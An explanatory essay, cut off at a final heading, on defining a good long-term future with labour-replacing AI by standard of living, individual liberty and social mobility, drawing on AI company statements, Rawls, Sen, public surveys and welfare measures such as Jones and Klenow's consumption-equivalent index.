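# Defining a good long-term outcome from AI by standard of living, individual liberty and social mobility

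## The question and the three criteria

Much of the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether people will survive it. Another part assumes that they will, and that AI will come to do most of the work people now do for pay, and asks what kind of society would then count as a success. Most households get most of their income from wages, and a better job is one of the most common ways to get ahead, so a society with little paid work would need other ways to determine who gets what and who can move up. Discussions of such a society often return to three criteria: how well people live materially, how free each person is, and whether people can still change their social position.

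These criteria take some work to apply, for example when deciding whether the following hypothetical country is a good outcome. AI does nearly all the work there, and almost no employer would pay for a person's work, so income comes from shares, land and a public dividend. The poorest household has a good house, a doctor on call and more free time than its grandparents had. Newspapers attack the government and nobody goes to prison for it. The families who owned the most when wages disappeared still own the most two generations later, in the same order. A girl whose family ranks twentieth in her town will still rank twentieth when she is old, because she has no way to move up, even though no law stops her.

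Someone who cares mainly about material welfare will probably say yes, and can add that the girl is far richer than her grandmother was. Someone who thinks birth should not settle a person's place will say the country has failed at something important. They disagree partly about values, and definitions will not resolve that. They also disagree partly about words, because "rich", "free" and "able to rise" each have several meanings, and the country does well on some and badly on others.

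### Labour-replacing AI and superintelligence

*Labour-replacing AI* is AI that does nearly all paid tasks better or more cheaply than people, so that most human labour loses its market value. That loss is essential to the definition, because AI could be better than people at everything without causing it. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that while AI can do only 90 per cent of a job, workers become more productive and better paid by doing the remaining 10 per cent. Even AI that does the whole job better can leave work for people if it is expensive to run, because its owners gain most by using it where its lead is largest and hiring people for the rest. Economists call this comparative advantage. Amodei expects it to protect human workers for a while, but not in the long run, once AI is cheap as well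 as capable.

OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* is the text of a Harvard lecture whose author speaks for himself, not for the company. It describes what a single firm might look like at that point. The firm's AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the manufacturing, and a human manager would only slow it down. Competition then gives the owners a strong reason to give up control to the AI systems.

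*Superintelligence* describes a level of capability. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) uses the word in its everyday sense, for software that can outperform humans at all kinds of tasks. Such software did not exist when the article appeared in April. *From AGI to ASI*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, sets the bar higher. According to Pethokoukis, in *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, the DeepMind paper reserves the word for a system that outperforms thousands of human experts working together for years. It uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system that matches or exceeds the median person across a very wide range of mental work.

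Labour-replacing AI and superintelligence can arrive separately. A system no cleverer than the median person could take away the market value of much office work if it cost a few cents an hour. A superintelligence that only a handful of laboratories could afford to run might leave most jobs in place. For judging how people live, whether AI replaces labour matters more than whether it is superintelligent.

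### Criterion, indicator and floor

A *criterion* is a respect in which a future can be good or bad. An *indicator* is a measurable quantity that stands in for a criterion. The standard of living is a criterion, and gross domestic product (GDP) per person and median household consumption are two of its indicators.

People easily mistake an indicator for what it measures, especially when it has worked well for a long time. Rudolf and Florence, who set out a hopeful vision of AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, report a correlation of 0.79 between GDP per person, on a logarithmic scale, and life satisfaction. They plot 142 countries and find none with high average satisfaction that lacks either wealth or plentiful energy. This is good evidence about the past, when people earned a large part of national income through work. If most of that income went instead to the owners of machines, GDP per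 person could rise tenfold while the median household gained nothing.

The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* argues that democracy, fairness and the economy have no value in themselves, and that people care about them because they affect lived experience. Liberty and social mobility would then be closer to indicators of wellbeing than to criteria in their own right. Many liberals would object that people can reasonably value making their own choices for its own sake, even when somebody else's plan would turn out better for them.

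A *floor* is the level of a criterion below which a future is unacceptable, whatever its other merits. For example, a country that jails its critics is unacceptable even if it feeds everyone well, because it falls below any plausible floor for liberty. As a working definition, a *dystopia* is roughly a future in which people survive but many of them live below at least one floor, with no realistic way to change that.

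### The three criteria

The *standard of living* is the goods, services, health and leisure that people can actually command, so a cure that most patients cannot get does not count. The criterion comes from welfare economics, which judges economic arrangements by how well off they leave people. Welfare economists have long looked beyond GDP. A VoxEU column on AI and automation, for instance, uses a method devised by the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow that also accounts for leisure, life expectancy and inequality. By that method, welfare in developed countries has grown faster than GDP, mostly because people live longer. The column also treats unemployment as "forced leisure", as free time is not always a gain to the person who has it.

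*Individual liberty* is a person's freedom to choose and act without interference and without depending on another's permission. The concern with interference comes from liberal political thought, from John Locke and John Stuart Mill onwards. The concern with dependence comes from an older republican tradition, which holds that a servant is unfree even under a kind master. Dependence matters in the hypothetical country. Nobody interferes with the girl from the twentieth family, but if most of her income is a dividend that a ministry could stop at will, her freedom depends on the ministry's goodwill.

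*Social mobility* is how far people's positions can differ from where they started or from their parents' positions. The ideal behind it is equality of opportunity, the view that talent and effort, rather than family, should decide who gets the better places in society. Social scientists measure mobility in two ways. *Absolute mobility* is the share of people who are better off than their parents were at the same age. *Relative mobility* is how weakly a person's rank depends on their parents' rank. In the hypothetical country, every child ends up richer than her parents but at the same rank, so absolute mobility is 100 per cent and relative mobility is zero. Conversely, a country in decline could reshuffle its ranks completely in each generation while nearly everyone ended up poorer than their parents. A *static society* is one in which relative positions no longer change, even if all its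 members are rich. Some writers expect labour-replacing AI to produce one.

Each of the three criteria has a long literature of its own, but no known text proposes exactly these three together as the test of a future with advanced AI, so no original author can settle how to interpret the combination. Other sets are possible. Rudolf and Florence, for example, base their vision on wealth, energy and self-actualisation, the psychologist Abraham Maslow's term for fulfilling one's potential. Their examples of life after scarcity include the French bourgeoisie and the Victorian upper class, who had money and leisure in societies where most people had no prospect of joining them.

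### What the leaders of AI companies promise

The people who build AI have given the most influential descriptions of the future they hope for from it, but it is hard to hold them to those descriptions. The Gradient's essay criticizes phrases such as "We should make sure AI is in service of humanity", which nobody can disagree with or turn into a law. A list of criteria lets readers check what a given promise covers.

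Amodei's essay is the most detailed of these visions, and he presents it as a picture of what could happen if everything goes right. It covers physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. On the standard of living, he puts GDP per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario" is annual growth of 20 per cent in the developing world, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's level in five to ten years. At that rate, leaving population growth aside, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's GDP per person was around $13,000 when he wrote, so reaching that level would take about ten years.

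Amodei is much less confident about liberty. He expects AI to improve health more or less by its nature, but sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy, since the same systems can give autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. He does hope that AI will give people more control over their own bodies and minds. Social mobility is not among his five areas. He comes closest to it when he worries that people who refuse AI's benefits could fall further and further behind and form an underclass, and when he hopes that poor countries will catch up with rich ones. But a country can catch up without any family in it changing its position relative to the others. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) described the earlier essay's aim as raising the quality of life for everyone.

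Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gives more weight to liberty. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He wants AI to spread power among many people and to leave users as much autonomy as the company reasonably can, and he expects new science to improve everyone's quality of life. On mobility, he suggests only that governments may need new economic models so that everyone can "participate in the value creation". Participation doesn't guarantee mobility, since a citizen who receives the same dividend every year participates without moving up.

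OpenAI came closest to naming all three in a policy paper of the same month, which Gardels quotes at length in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The company wants living standards to rise through lower costs and better health and education. It wants AI to expand individual agency and give people real influence at work, in markets and in politics. It also says that everyone should have the opportunity to participate in what AI creates.

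| Text | Standard of living | Individual liberty | Social mobility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | Yes, at length: cures, growth, food | Yes: democracy, rights, control over one's own body and mind | Only at the edges: unequal access, a possible underclass |
| Altman, April 2026 | Yes: prosperity, new science | Yes: autonomy, dispersed power | By implication: everyone takes part in creating value |
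| OpenAI's policy paper, in Gardels, April 2026 | Yes: lower costs, health, education | Yes: agency, privacy, influence | In part: opportunity, but no mention of rank or origin as a test |

OpenAI's newer statement, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), puts still more emphasis on freedom and control. It mentions treatments for diseases and new businesses, but mainly calls for people to preserve individual agency, freedom and humanity's control over its own future. To that end, the company proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Humanity's control does not guarantee individual liberty, though the two are easily confused. A government could keep every AI system under human control and still leave its citizens very little freedom.

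All these texts come from companies with something to sell, and Amodei worries about sounding like a propagandist. They are better evidence of what the companies want the public to expect than of what will happen, but the gap in them is still informative. Their most concrete promises concern health and income, which technology can improve fairly directly. They present liberty as something people will have to fight for or design, and they hardly discuss whether a poor family's child could overtake a rich family's child.

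### Judging, forecasting and choosing a policy

People tend to mix up three questions about the future with AI: what would be good, what is likely, and what governments or companies should do. The three criteria define only what would be good.

In his discussion of governance, Amodei judges that authoritarian rule with powerful AI would be terrible and forecasts that AI will have no built-in tendency to favour democracy. His policy is for democracies to form a coalition, secure the supply of chips and gain a lead over their rivals. A reader could accept the judgement and the forecast but reject the coalition, for example because it might start an arms race.

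Public arguments often confuse these questions. Elon Musk has predicted that money will stop mattering. The investor Vinod Khosla replied that this would be true in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*. Khosla's condition corrects the forecast and hints at a policy, but it leaves open whether a country where money no longer mattered would be a good one, since the girl from the twentieth family might live in such a country. A cruder mistake is to treat an outcome as good because it is likely, when a flood can be likely and still be bad. Rudolf and Florence find this mistake in effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Its figurehead argues that since nobody can stop the acceleration, "[y]ou might as well embrace it".

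There is a practical reason to define a good outcome before choosing policies. *The Silent Consensus* warns that people without a sense of which long-term futures they want could make wise decisions at every step and still arrive somewhere they dislike. Some planning methods require this order. RAND (2025) describes a workshop in Washington that used backcasting, in which participants imagine themselves in a desired future and work out pathways that could lead to it, so somebody must first say what makes that future desirable. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) addresses the policy side. It examines what is distinctive about a world with superintelligent AI and derives from this the considerations that long-term policy should weigh more heavily.

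OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund shows how the criteria can inform a policy debate. As a starting point for discussion, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, whatever their starting wealth, and could pay out the returns directly. Judged by the standard of living, the fund looks attractive, since even a modest dividend makes a large difference to a household with no other income. However, it would not by itself increase relative mobility, because an equal payment to every citizen narrows the proportional gap between rich and poor while leaving everyone in the same order. Whether that is a serious fault depends on how much relative mobility matters, and forecasting the fund's returns would not settle that.

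Forecasts matter mainly for judging whether a future is a *utopia*, which here means close to the best that could feasibly be reached, because what is feasible depends on what the technology turns out to do. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects asteroid mining, nuclear fusion and "radical abundance", as Pethokoukis recounts, while *From AGI to ASI* cautions that even superintelligence might not cure ageing or restore the climate. The floors depend much less on which forecast is right, because a person who may not speak freely or cannot get a doctor is badly off in either case.

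## How to choose criteria for a good future

Standard of living, individual liberty and social mobility are only one possible set of criteria for judging a future with AI. Anyone proposing these or other criteria can test each one by asking whether people want it for its own sake, whether people with very different aims would all want it, what it lets them do with their lives, and whether the public mentions it in surveys. The tests can give conflicting results, and a criterion that fails one of them may still be worth including.

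### Ends and means

People want some things for their own sake and others only for what they lead to. One way to test a possible criterion is to imagine two societies that differ in it but are alike in everything else people care about. Anyone who still prefers one society to the other values that criterion for its own sake.

One test for a criterion is whether people value it for itself, and not only for what it leads to. Health passes easily, but money does not, since a larger bank balance adds little for someone whose food, housing, medicine and security would stay the same. If the citizens of two countries lived identical lives, but the police in one would have stopped anybody who tried to live differently, many people would rather live in the other, which suggests they value liberty for itself. Opinions divide much more on social mobility. If two countries had the same incomes, freedoms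 and gap between top and bottom, but children inherited their parents' rank in only one of them, people with no preference between the two would value mobility only as a means.

The distinction between means and ends matters because a means loses its value once people can reach the end in another way. For most households, a job is a means to an income. If a public dividend supplied that income, the number of jobs would be a poor measure of how well people live, unless they also value work for itself. Experts disagree about what is a means and what is an end even on narrow topics. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on openness, which is roughly how much developers publish about their AI models. The participants held conflicting views on whether openness was a goal in itself or a means to other goals.

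### Goods that suit many different aims

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls looked for goods that people could agree on without agreeing about how to live. A missionary and a banker want very different lives, but both need some income and the freedom to pursue their plans. Rawls used the term *primary goods* for things that rational people want whatever else they want. His list includes basic rights and liberties, free choice of occupation, access to positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. He counted health and intelligence as natural primary goods, which institutions can influence but cannot distribute directly.

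To work out how a society should distribute these goods, Rawls imagined people choosing its basic rules behind a *veil of ignorance*. They do not know their own class, talents, religion or aims, or even which generation they belong to, so they cannot bend the rules in their own favour. Rawls argued that they would put equal basic liberties first. Someone who might belong to a small religious minority, for example, has a strong reason to protect freedom of worship. In a society with labour-replacing AI, they would not know whether they had inherited shares in an AI company or were grandchildren of its former cleaners.

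Standard of living and liberty appear almost by name on Rawls's list of primary goods. Social mobility appears only partly, as free choice of occupation and access to positions. Rawls covered the rest with a rule for distributing the goods, fair equality of opportunity, under which people with equal talent and equal willingness to use it should have equal prospects, whatever class they come from.

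The philosopher William MacAskill applies the idea to whole societies. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he suggests that some things benefit a society whatever future its members are aiming for, and calls them societal primary goods. His provisional list has five:

- plenty of material goods
- advanced science and technology
- ways for rivals to cooperate, so that they avoid wars and other contests that leave everyone worse off
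- the capacity to profit from trade
- a very small chance of catastrophe

Of the three criteria, MacAskill's list includes only the standard of living, and only for society as a whole, since a country could be abundant while most of its people had little. MacAskill adds some conditions that help a society steer, such as people reflecting on their values and better arguments winning debates over time. Both seem to require free speech, so liberty matters as a means to them. Mobility isn't included even as a means, and the hypothetical country where every family keeps its rank could score well on all five goods. Leaving mobility out is weak evidence against it as a criterion, because the list is for judging whether a society is a *viatopia*, MacAskill's term for one on course for an excellent future, and a society can be on course while some of its members live badly.

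### What people are able to do and be

The economist Amartya Sen objected that Rawls's primary goods are mostly means, and that people differ in what they can do with them. For example, a wheelchair user can't get around a city full of stairs as easily as a runner with the same income. Sen proposed to look instead at *capabilities*, meaning what people are actually able to do and be. This distinguishes someone who is fasting from someone who is starving, since the person fasting is able to eat.

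Sen declined to fix a list of capabilities because he thought public discussion should settle which ones matter. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, free use of the mind, play, belonging with others, and control over one's political and material surroundings. She holds that a just society must bring everyone up to a threshold in each. Defenders of primary goods reply that governments can check people's rights and incomes far more easily than what people are able to do, and that a long list of capabilities may favour one idea of the good life.

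This approach makes the line between standard of living and liberty less sharp. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) explains that Sen thought real freedom requires both an absence of interference and conditions that enable people to act. A woman who lacks health care and is too ill to leave her house also lacks freedom of movement. There is still good reason to keep the two criteria separate, because a government can provide excellent hospitals and jail its critics, and good health care could mask that repression in a single score for freedom.

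The capability approach is less useful for judging social mobility. It concerns how many good options a person has, and someone can have many without ever changing rank. Nussbaum comes closest to addressing mobility when she includes the right to seek employment on an equal basis with others. But if no employer wants to hire anyone, that right doesn't help anyone, even though everyone has it equally.

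### What people tell surveys

Philosophers can only reason about what people would want, so it helps to ask people directly. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot Claude to an interview with a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part (*What 81,000 people want from AI*). They described what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and Claude then classified each answer by its main wish. In a separate survey for Anthropic (2026), the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States in November and December 2025, with answers weighted to match the census. For *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the Collective Intelligence Project, which is not an AI company, asked 1,041 people in 64 countries to describe the economic future they wanted from AI.

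| Who answered | How they answered | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude users, Anthropic | In their own words, one main wish each | Professional excellence 18.8%, personal transformation 13.7%, help managing life 13.5%, more free time 11.1%, financial independence 9.7% |
| US public, Anthropic | Top three hopes from a list of 17 | Curing diseases 48%, helping people with disabilities 36%, technological progress 23%, making life easier 23% |
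| Online panel in 64 countries, Collective Intelligence Project | Top three priorities for the future | Healthcare 43%, food and water 38%, meaningful work 35% |

Standard of living does well in all three, especially if it includes health and free time. Liberty appears among the fears but hardly among the hopes. About 22 per cent of the Claude users worried about losing autonomy, for example because AI would make decisions without oversight, and 13 per cent worried about surveillance and privacy. People who already feel free may see liberty as something AI could take away rather than give them.

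Some of the Claude users clearly wanted to move up. Nearly 9 per cent wanted help starting or growing a business. This was most common in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East and Latin America, where people described AI as a way around a lack of funding and staff. Among entrepreneurs, small business owners and others working for themselves, 47 per cent said AI had already brought them real economic gains, compared with 14 per cent of employees of institutions. But a person may want to move up without caring whether society lets everyone do so.

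Attitudes to work are just as hard to interpret. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked people to choose between a society with guaranteed jobs and one with a guaranteed income, 52 per cent chose jobs and 39 per cent chose income. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved in the survey, told TIME (2026) that people have more confidence in "their ability to get ahead through work" than in getting a good income from an AI economy. If she is right, the result supports social mobility as a criterion. But respondents mostly cited identity, purpose and social connection, which a job could provide to someone who never got a promotion. Only 27 per cent said their current job met their own definition of a good one.

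American polling raises a similar difficulty. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports a poll in which Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 people to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Asked who should own the machines, respondents most often chose every citizen, in equal shares. Like OpenAI's proposed wealth fund, equal shares would leave families ranked in the same order. In another poll, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 64 per cent of Americans thought things were rigged for the elite, while 26 per cent thought that people who work hard and play by the rules can get ahead. Many people evidently resent being kept from moving up, though the question also mentioned big corporations playing by their own rules, and some respondents may have been angrier about that.

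The wording of survey questions and the presentation of results can matter a great deal. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticizes Blue Rose for leading an AI report with the finding that 69 per cent of Americans expect superintelligent AI to be mostly harmful, and burying the near-even split between optimists and pessimists. The surveys have other limits too. Anthropic interviewed people who already liked Claude enough to keep using it, and asked about their hopes before their fears. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited online, and 67 per cent of its respondents were under 35.

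A deeper problem is that people answer surveys quickly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses a survey in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described in their own words how an AI should behave. They wrote 40 words on average, and the paper treats their answers as "top of mind" preferences rather than considered ones. The nonprofit Fathom sought more considered answers in a US survey for *AI Governance* in the spring of 2026. Respondents first rated twenty principles for a good future with AI, then saw the same principles with a downside attached, and finally chose between conflicting principles. Support for sharing AI's benefits was "wide but shallow", as most people agreed with it but ranked it well below safety for children and holding companies accountable. A survey on social mobility would need the same design, such as asking people to choose between a richer society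 where ranks never change and a poorer one where they do.

### How wants change as countries get richer

All these surveys record what people want now, at today's incomes. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used several decades of opinion surveys from many countries to study how wants change with wealth. According to Kenworthy's (2024) summary, they found that once people can count on survival and a decent standard of living, they care less about traditional authority and more about fairness and personal freedom. People in richer countries attach more importance to living in a democracy, and are more likely to accept divorce and homosexuality and to reject the idea that men have a stronger claim to scarce jobs than women.

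If the pattern held, liberty would matter more and more to people as AI made them richer, which is a good reason to include it even though few people ask for it today. There are several reasons for caution:

- People's values tend to form in their teens and early adult years and then persist, so societies change mainly as younger generations replace older ones. AI might raise incomes much faster than that.
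- The shift depends on people feeling secure, and Kenworthy notes that it can stall or reverse in recessions. If AI raised GDP while millions of people feared for their income, they might come to care less about freedom.
- Most of the trend lines in Kenworthy's charts leave out oil-rich countries. These countries get much of their income from a resource and not from their citizens' work, so they are probably the closest existing parallel to an economy run by AI.
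- "Fairness" here means democracy and equal treatment of women and immigrants. None of it shows that richer publics care more about whether a poor family's child can overtake a rich family's child.

The surveys also cover only the range of incomes that countries have reached so far. They cannot show what people would want if they were fifty times richer, or if nobody had worked for three generations.

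### Where each criterion is weakest

Standard of living is weakest as a criterion when it is treated as an end in itself, because most goods and services are means to other ends and matter less once people have enough of them. This is a better argument for ensuring a minimum standard of living than for counting every further increase as an improvement.

Liberty is weakest as a criterion where people disagree about who should have it. A believer who wants the state to enforce religious law may value his own freedom to worship but not a neighbour's freedom to blaspheme. Rawls would ask him to choose from behind a veil of ignorance, as if he might be the neighbour. He can reply that he is not the neighbour, and that the veil already assumes the equal respect for different beliefs that he rejects.

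Social mobility is the hardest of the three criteria to justify. Absolute mobility adds little to the list, because it mostly tracks changes in the standard of living. Relative mobility, which concerns rank, is usually defended as a means to other ends. It helps talented people reach the jobs where they are most useful, and it gives people a reason to make an effort. Both arguments are much weaker when AI does nearly all the work. The argument that mobility stops a ruling class from becoming permanent holds up better, though a country could also limit the power of rich families through courts and elections.

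The veil of ignorance gives only limited support for social mobility as a criterion. Suppose a town has 100 families, ranked from 1 to 100, and a person has an equal chance of being born into any of them. Her expected rank is 50.5 whether everyone keeps the rank they were born to or the town reshuffles ranks every generation. If she cared only about her average rank, she would have no reason to prefer the mobile town. A cautious person might still want ranks to change within a lifetime, to avoid the risk of spending her whole life at the bottom.

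The remaining claim is that it is unfair for birth to fix a person's place, even if everyone is rich and free. Rawls's emphasis on self-respect gives this some support, because a girl who learns that nothing she does can change her position may reasonably feel that her society does not take her efforts seriously. People who accept the claim have a reason to treat social mobility as a criterion in its own right, but even those who reject it should watch for falling mobility, as a sign that a few families may be gaining too much power.

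### Rival lists

Fourie's framework, which is for policymakers deciding how to respond to a new AI system, starts from a different list, the seventeen Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) that the United Nations adopted in 2015 for 2030. Fourie sorts the goals by the kind of freedom they support. Those on poverty, food, health, education, water, energy and housing concern people's capabilities. Those on decent work, infrastructure, inequality, the environment, and peaceful and just institutions concern their opportunities. He leaves out the goal on partnership because it is mainly about how countries cooperate. In the framework, affected citizens, experts and developers then discuss whether the AI system would enable or constrain each item.

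Fourie grants that the SDGs were not written with AI in mind, but he chose them because they are one of the few lists of goals that countries around the world still broadly accept. On living standards, the list is far more detailed than the three criteria, but civil liberties and equal opportunity appear mostly as targets under broader goals. The list also treats work as an end rather than a means. One of the goals is full employment and decent work for all, so a country where AI replaced labour would fail it even if everyone lived well without a job.

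Post-growth writers, who reject GDP growth as a goal for rich countries, make a more fundamental objection. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes guiding AI with economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut framework. The Doughnut's inner ring is a social foundation of needs such as health, education and energy, and its outer ring is a ceiling of planetary boundaries, such as limits on climate change and water use. In this framework, a good society meets everyone's needs while staying within those boundaries.

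O'Neill and colleagues base this list partly on factual claims. They argue that economic activity is tightly coupled to energy and material use, that humanity has already crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, and that extra income does little for wellbeing once people have met their needs. They also think that a society should aim for enough of everything rather than as much as possible of one thing, and that success on one threshold cannot make up for failure on another. In one hypothetical scenario, AI improves health, education and access to energy but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion. On this view, the improvements would not make up for the harms.

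The Doughnut exposes a gap in the three criteria, none of which mentions nature. Their defenders can answer that a ruined climate would lower later generations' standard of living, so the list already includes the environment as a means. That will not satisfy anyone who thinks a forest has value apart from its use to people. The post-growth list has a difficulty with liberty, because O'Neill and colleagues want communities to decide together what counts as enough, and a person whose neighbours vote for less than she wants may experience the result as interference. Like the SDGs, the post-growth list pays much more attention to inequality than to social mobility.

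### How the choice goes wrong

People who choose criteria for a good future may project their own tastes onto their descendants. MacAskill points out that many alleged utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, look quite dystopian today, and that later generations found their designers' mistakes obvious. The preference for guaranteed jobs may be a taste of this kind, since it comes from people who have always needed work to earn money and respect. Even now the reasons for it vary widely. When the Collective Intelligence Project showed people the claim that a guaranteed income would breed laziness and corruption, 10 per cent of Buddhist participants agreed, compared with 75 per cent of participants in Indonesia. An interest in rank could be just as specific to a time and place, which counts against relative mobility as a criterion. Liberty is a safer choice because it lets later generations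 live by tastes that nobody now foresees.

People also tend to choose criteria that are easy to count. Fourie cites a comparison of 43 national AI strategies with the global indices that rank countries on AI. The strategies discussed effects on society, but the indices largely left them out, so a government trying to climb the rankings would have little reason to pursue them. Fourie's own method avoids this problem by recording arguments instead of scores, but it can't be used to tell which of two countries is doing better.

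Finally, the organisations that write a list of criteria may be the ones it will be used to judge. Smith and colleagues warn that a few companies have so much influence over the debate that they may narrow the range of AI futures people imagine. Anthropic wrote the list of 17 hopes in its American survey and used its own model to sort the wishes of the Claude users. To its credit, it also reported that only 15 per cent of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The figure for independent experts was 43 per cent. Governments have the same conflict of interest with the SDGs, which they negotiated themselves.

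Rawls's choosers avoid the problem because they do not know whether they will be the ones in power. Real institutions can only approximate this ignorance. One option is a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected members of the public study an issue and make recommendations. The Edinburgh Futures Institute describes a proposal for a permanent assembly on AI in the United Kingdom, where 60 per cent of adults feel they have no meaningful input into government decisions about the technology. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* took place in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, alongside a survey of 734 residents. Random selection makes it hard for a company or a ministry to fill an assembly with supporters, but the organisers still choose the question and the experts who brief the members.

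## Measuring the standard of living when AI does much of the work

The standard of living has the best statistics of the three criteria, because governments have measured income and spending for most of a century. Nearly all of those statistics come from economies where most households live on wages, and some become much less informative when that is no longer true.

### GDP per person and median consumption

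GDP is the market value of everything a country produces in a year, and GDP per person is that value divided by the population. GDP per person works well for comparing today's countries. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2010) compared it with a much fuller measure of welfare in 13 countries and found a correlation of 0.98. The correlation is so high partly because countries differ so much in income, with incomes in the richest more than 64 times those in the poorest. The two measures still differed by about 35 per cent in a typical country.

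GDP per person has two faults that AI could make much worse. It includes investment, so a country that put half its output into data centres would have a high GDP per person while its people consumed little. It is also an average, so it doesn't show how that output is shared.

Median consumption avoids both problems. Statisticians rank everyone by how much they consume and take the amount consumed by the person in the middle. They can include the value of public services such as schools and clinics, which might become a large part of what a household without wages receives. But the poorest fifth of the country could go hungry without changing the median. It also leaves out how long the person in the middle lives and how many hours they have to work.

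### Consumption-equivalent welfare

Jones and Klenow's measure, which the VoxEU column used, fills these gaps. They imagine a person behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, who will spend her whole life in one country without knowing how rich, busy or healthy she will be. They then work out what fraction of American consumption would make her indifferent between a random life in the United States and a random life in the other country. That fraction, λ, is the other country's *consumption-equivalent welfare*. In the simplest version of their calculation:

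log λ = ((e₁ − e₀) / e₀) × u₁ + (log c₁ − log c₀) + (v(ℓ₁) − v(ℓ₀)) − ½(σ₁² − σ₀²)

The subscript 0 stands for the United States and 1 for the other country. Life expectancy is e, average consumption is c, and the share of waking time that people do not spend on paid work is ℓ. The function v converts ℓ into welfare. The variance of the logarithm of consumption, σ², measures inequality, and u₁ is the value of an average year of life in the other country.

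- The life expectancy term multiplies the proportional gap in length of life by what a year of life is worth. A year counts for less in a poor country, with the odd result that Malawi, where people could expect to live about 50 years, loses less on this term than South Africa, where they could expect 61.
- The consumption term compares averages on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 a year adds as much as going from one million to two million.
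- The leisure term gives credit for free time, including time people spend cooking or looking after children at home.
- The inequality term lowers the score of an unequal country, because to someone behind the veil such a country is a gamble, and the extra money she would enjoy if rich is worth less to her than the money she would miss if poor.

France shows how much these terms can matter. In 2005 its GDP per person was 67 per cent of the American figure, and its consumption per person was 60 per cent. But the French lived about three years longer than Americans, worked an average of 535 hours a year per person, compared with 877 in the United States, and shared consumption more equally. Using household surveys and a version of the formula that also counts inequality in working hours, Jones and Klenow put French welfare at 92 per cent of the American level.

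The leisure term needs careful interpretation in an economy run by AI. With the values Jones and Klenow use for the United States, ending all paid work while consumption stayed the same would count about as much as raising consumption by 40 to 50 per cent. Many people would welcome this, but the formula counts the same gain for someone who has lost a job she loved.

The formula also gives the same result whether people keep one level of consumption from birth or draw a new one every year. A static society and a very mobile one can therefore get the same score, so social mobility needs its own indicator. Jones and Klenow also leave out political freedom, public safety, the environment and nonfatal illness. In a later appendix, they add that the index uses a single year's data and assumes that death rates and leisure at each age will stay the same, which is a strong assumption if AI is about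 to change both.

### A hundred people and ten owners

Output per person can rise sharply while median income stays the same. In a hypothetical town, a hundred people each earn 50,000 a year and spend all of it. AI then raises the town's total output tenfold, from 5 million to 50 million. The ten people who own the machines now receive 4.55 million each, while the other ninety still get 50,000.

| Indicator | Before | After | Change |
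|---|---|---|---|
| Mean income | 50,000 | 500,000 | Tenfold |
| Median income | 50,000 | 50,000 | None |
| Geometric mean | 50,000 | About 78,500 | Up 57% |

The geometric mean of a hundred incomes is the hundredth root of their product. Each owner is 91 times richer, so the geometric mean rises by a factor of 91 to the power of one tenth, or about 1.57. If people live as long and work as much as before, Jones and Klenow's measure changes by the same factor, because both measures average the logarithms of what people consume.

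The 57 per cent is what the change would be worth to a stranger who had an equal chance of becoming any of the hundred people in the town, none of whom is 57 per cent better off. The figure can also keep rising while the ninety gain nothing, since another tenfold increase in the owners' incomes would raise it by a further 26 per cent.

The simple formula would be less accurate here. Its inequality term assumes that consumption follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which is roughly true of many countries today but not of a town with ten owners and ninety others. If we put the town's mean and variance into the formula, welfare appears to quadruple. The survey-based version avoids this error because it uses each household's actual consumption, which makes it better for an economy where most income comes from capital.

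So far prices have not changed. Suppose the ninety each spend 30 per cent of their budget, or 15,000, on housing, and its price doubles because the owners are buying second homes and larger plots. What the typical person used to buy now costs 65,000, with 30,000 for housing and 35,000 for everything else. Her income of 50,000 is about 23 per cent short of that, even though the town produces ten times as much as before.

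She can reduce her loss by moving somewhere smaller. If she always spends 30 per cent of her income on housing, the usual economic model puts her loss at about 19 per cent. Cheaper goods could also help, but the price of everything except housing would have to fall by 43 per cent before she could again afford everything she had before. Median income would not reflect any of this unless it is adjusted for the prices she pays.

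### New goods and free goods

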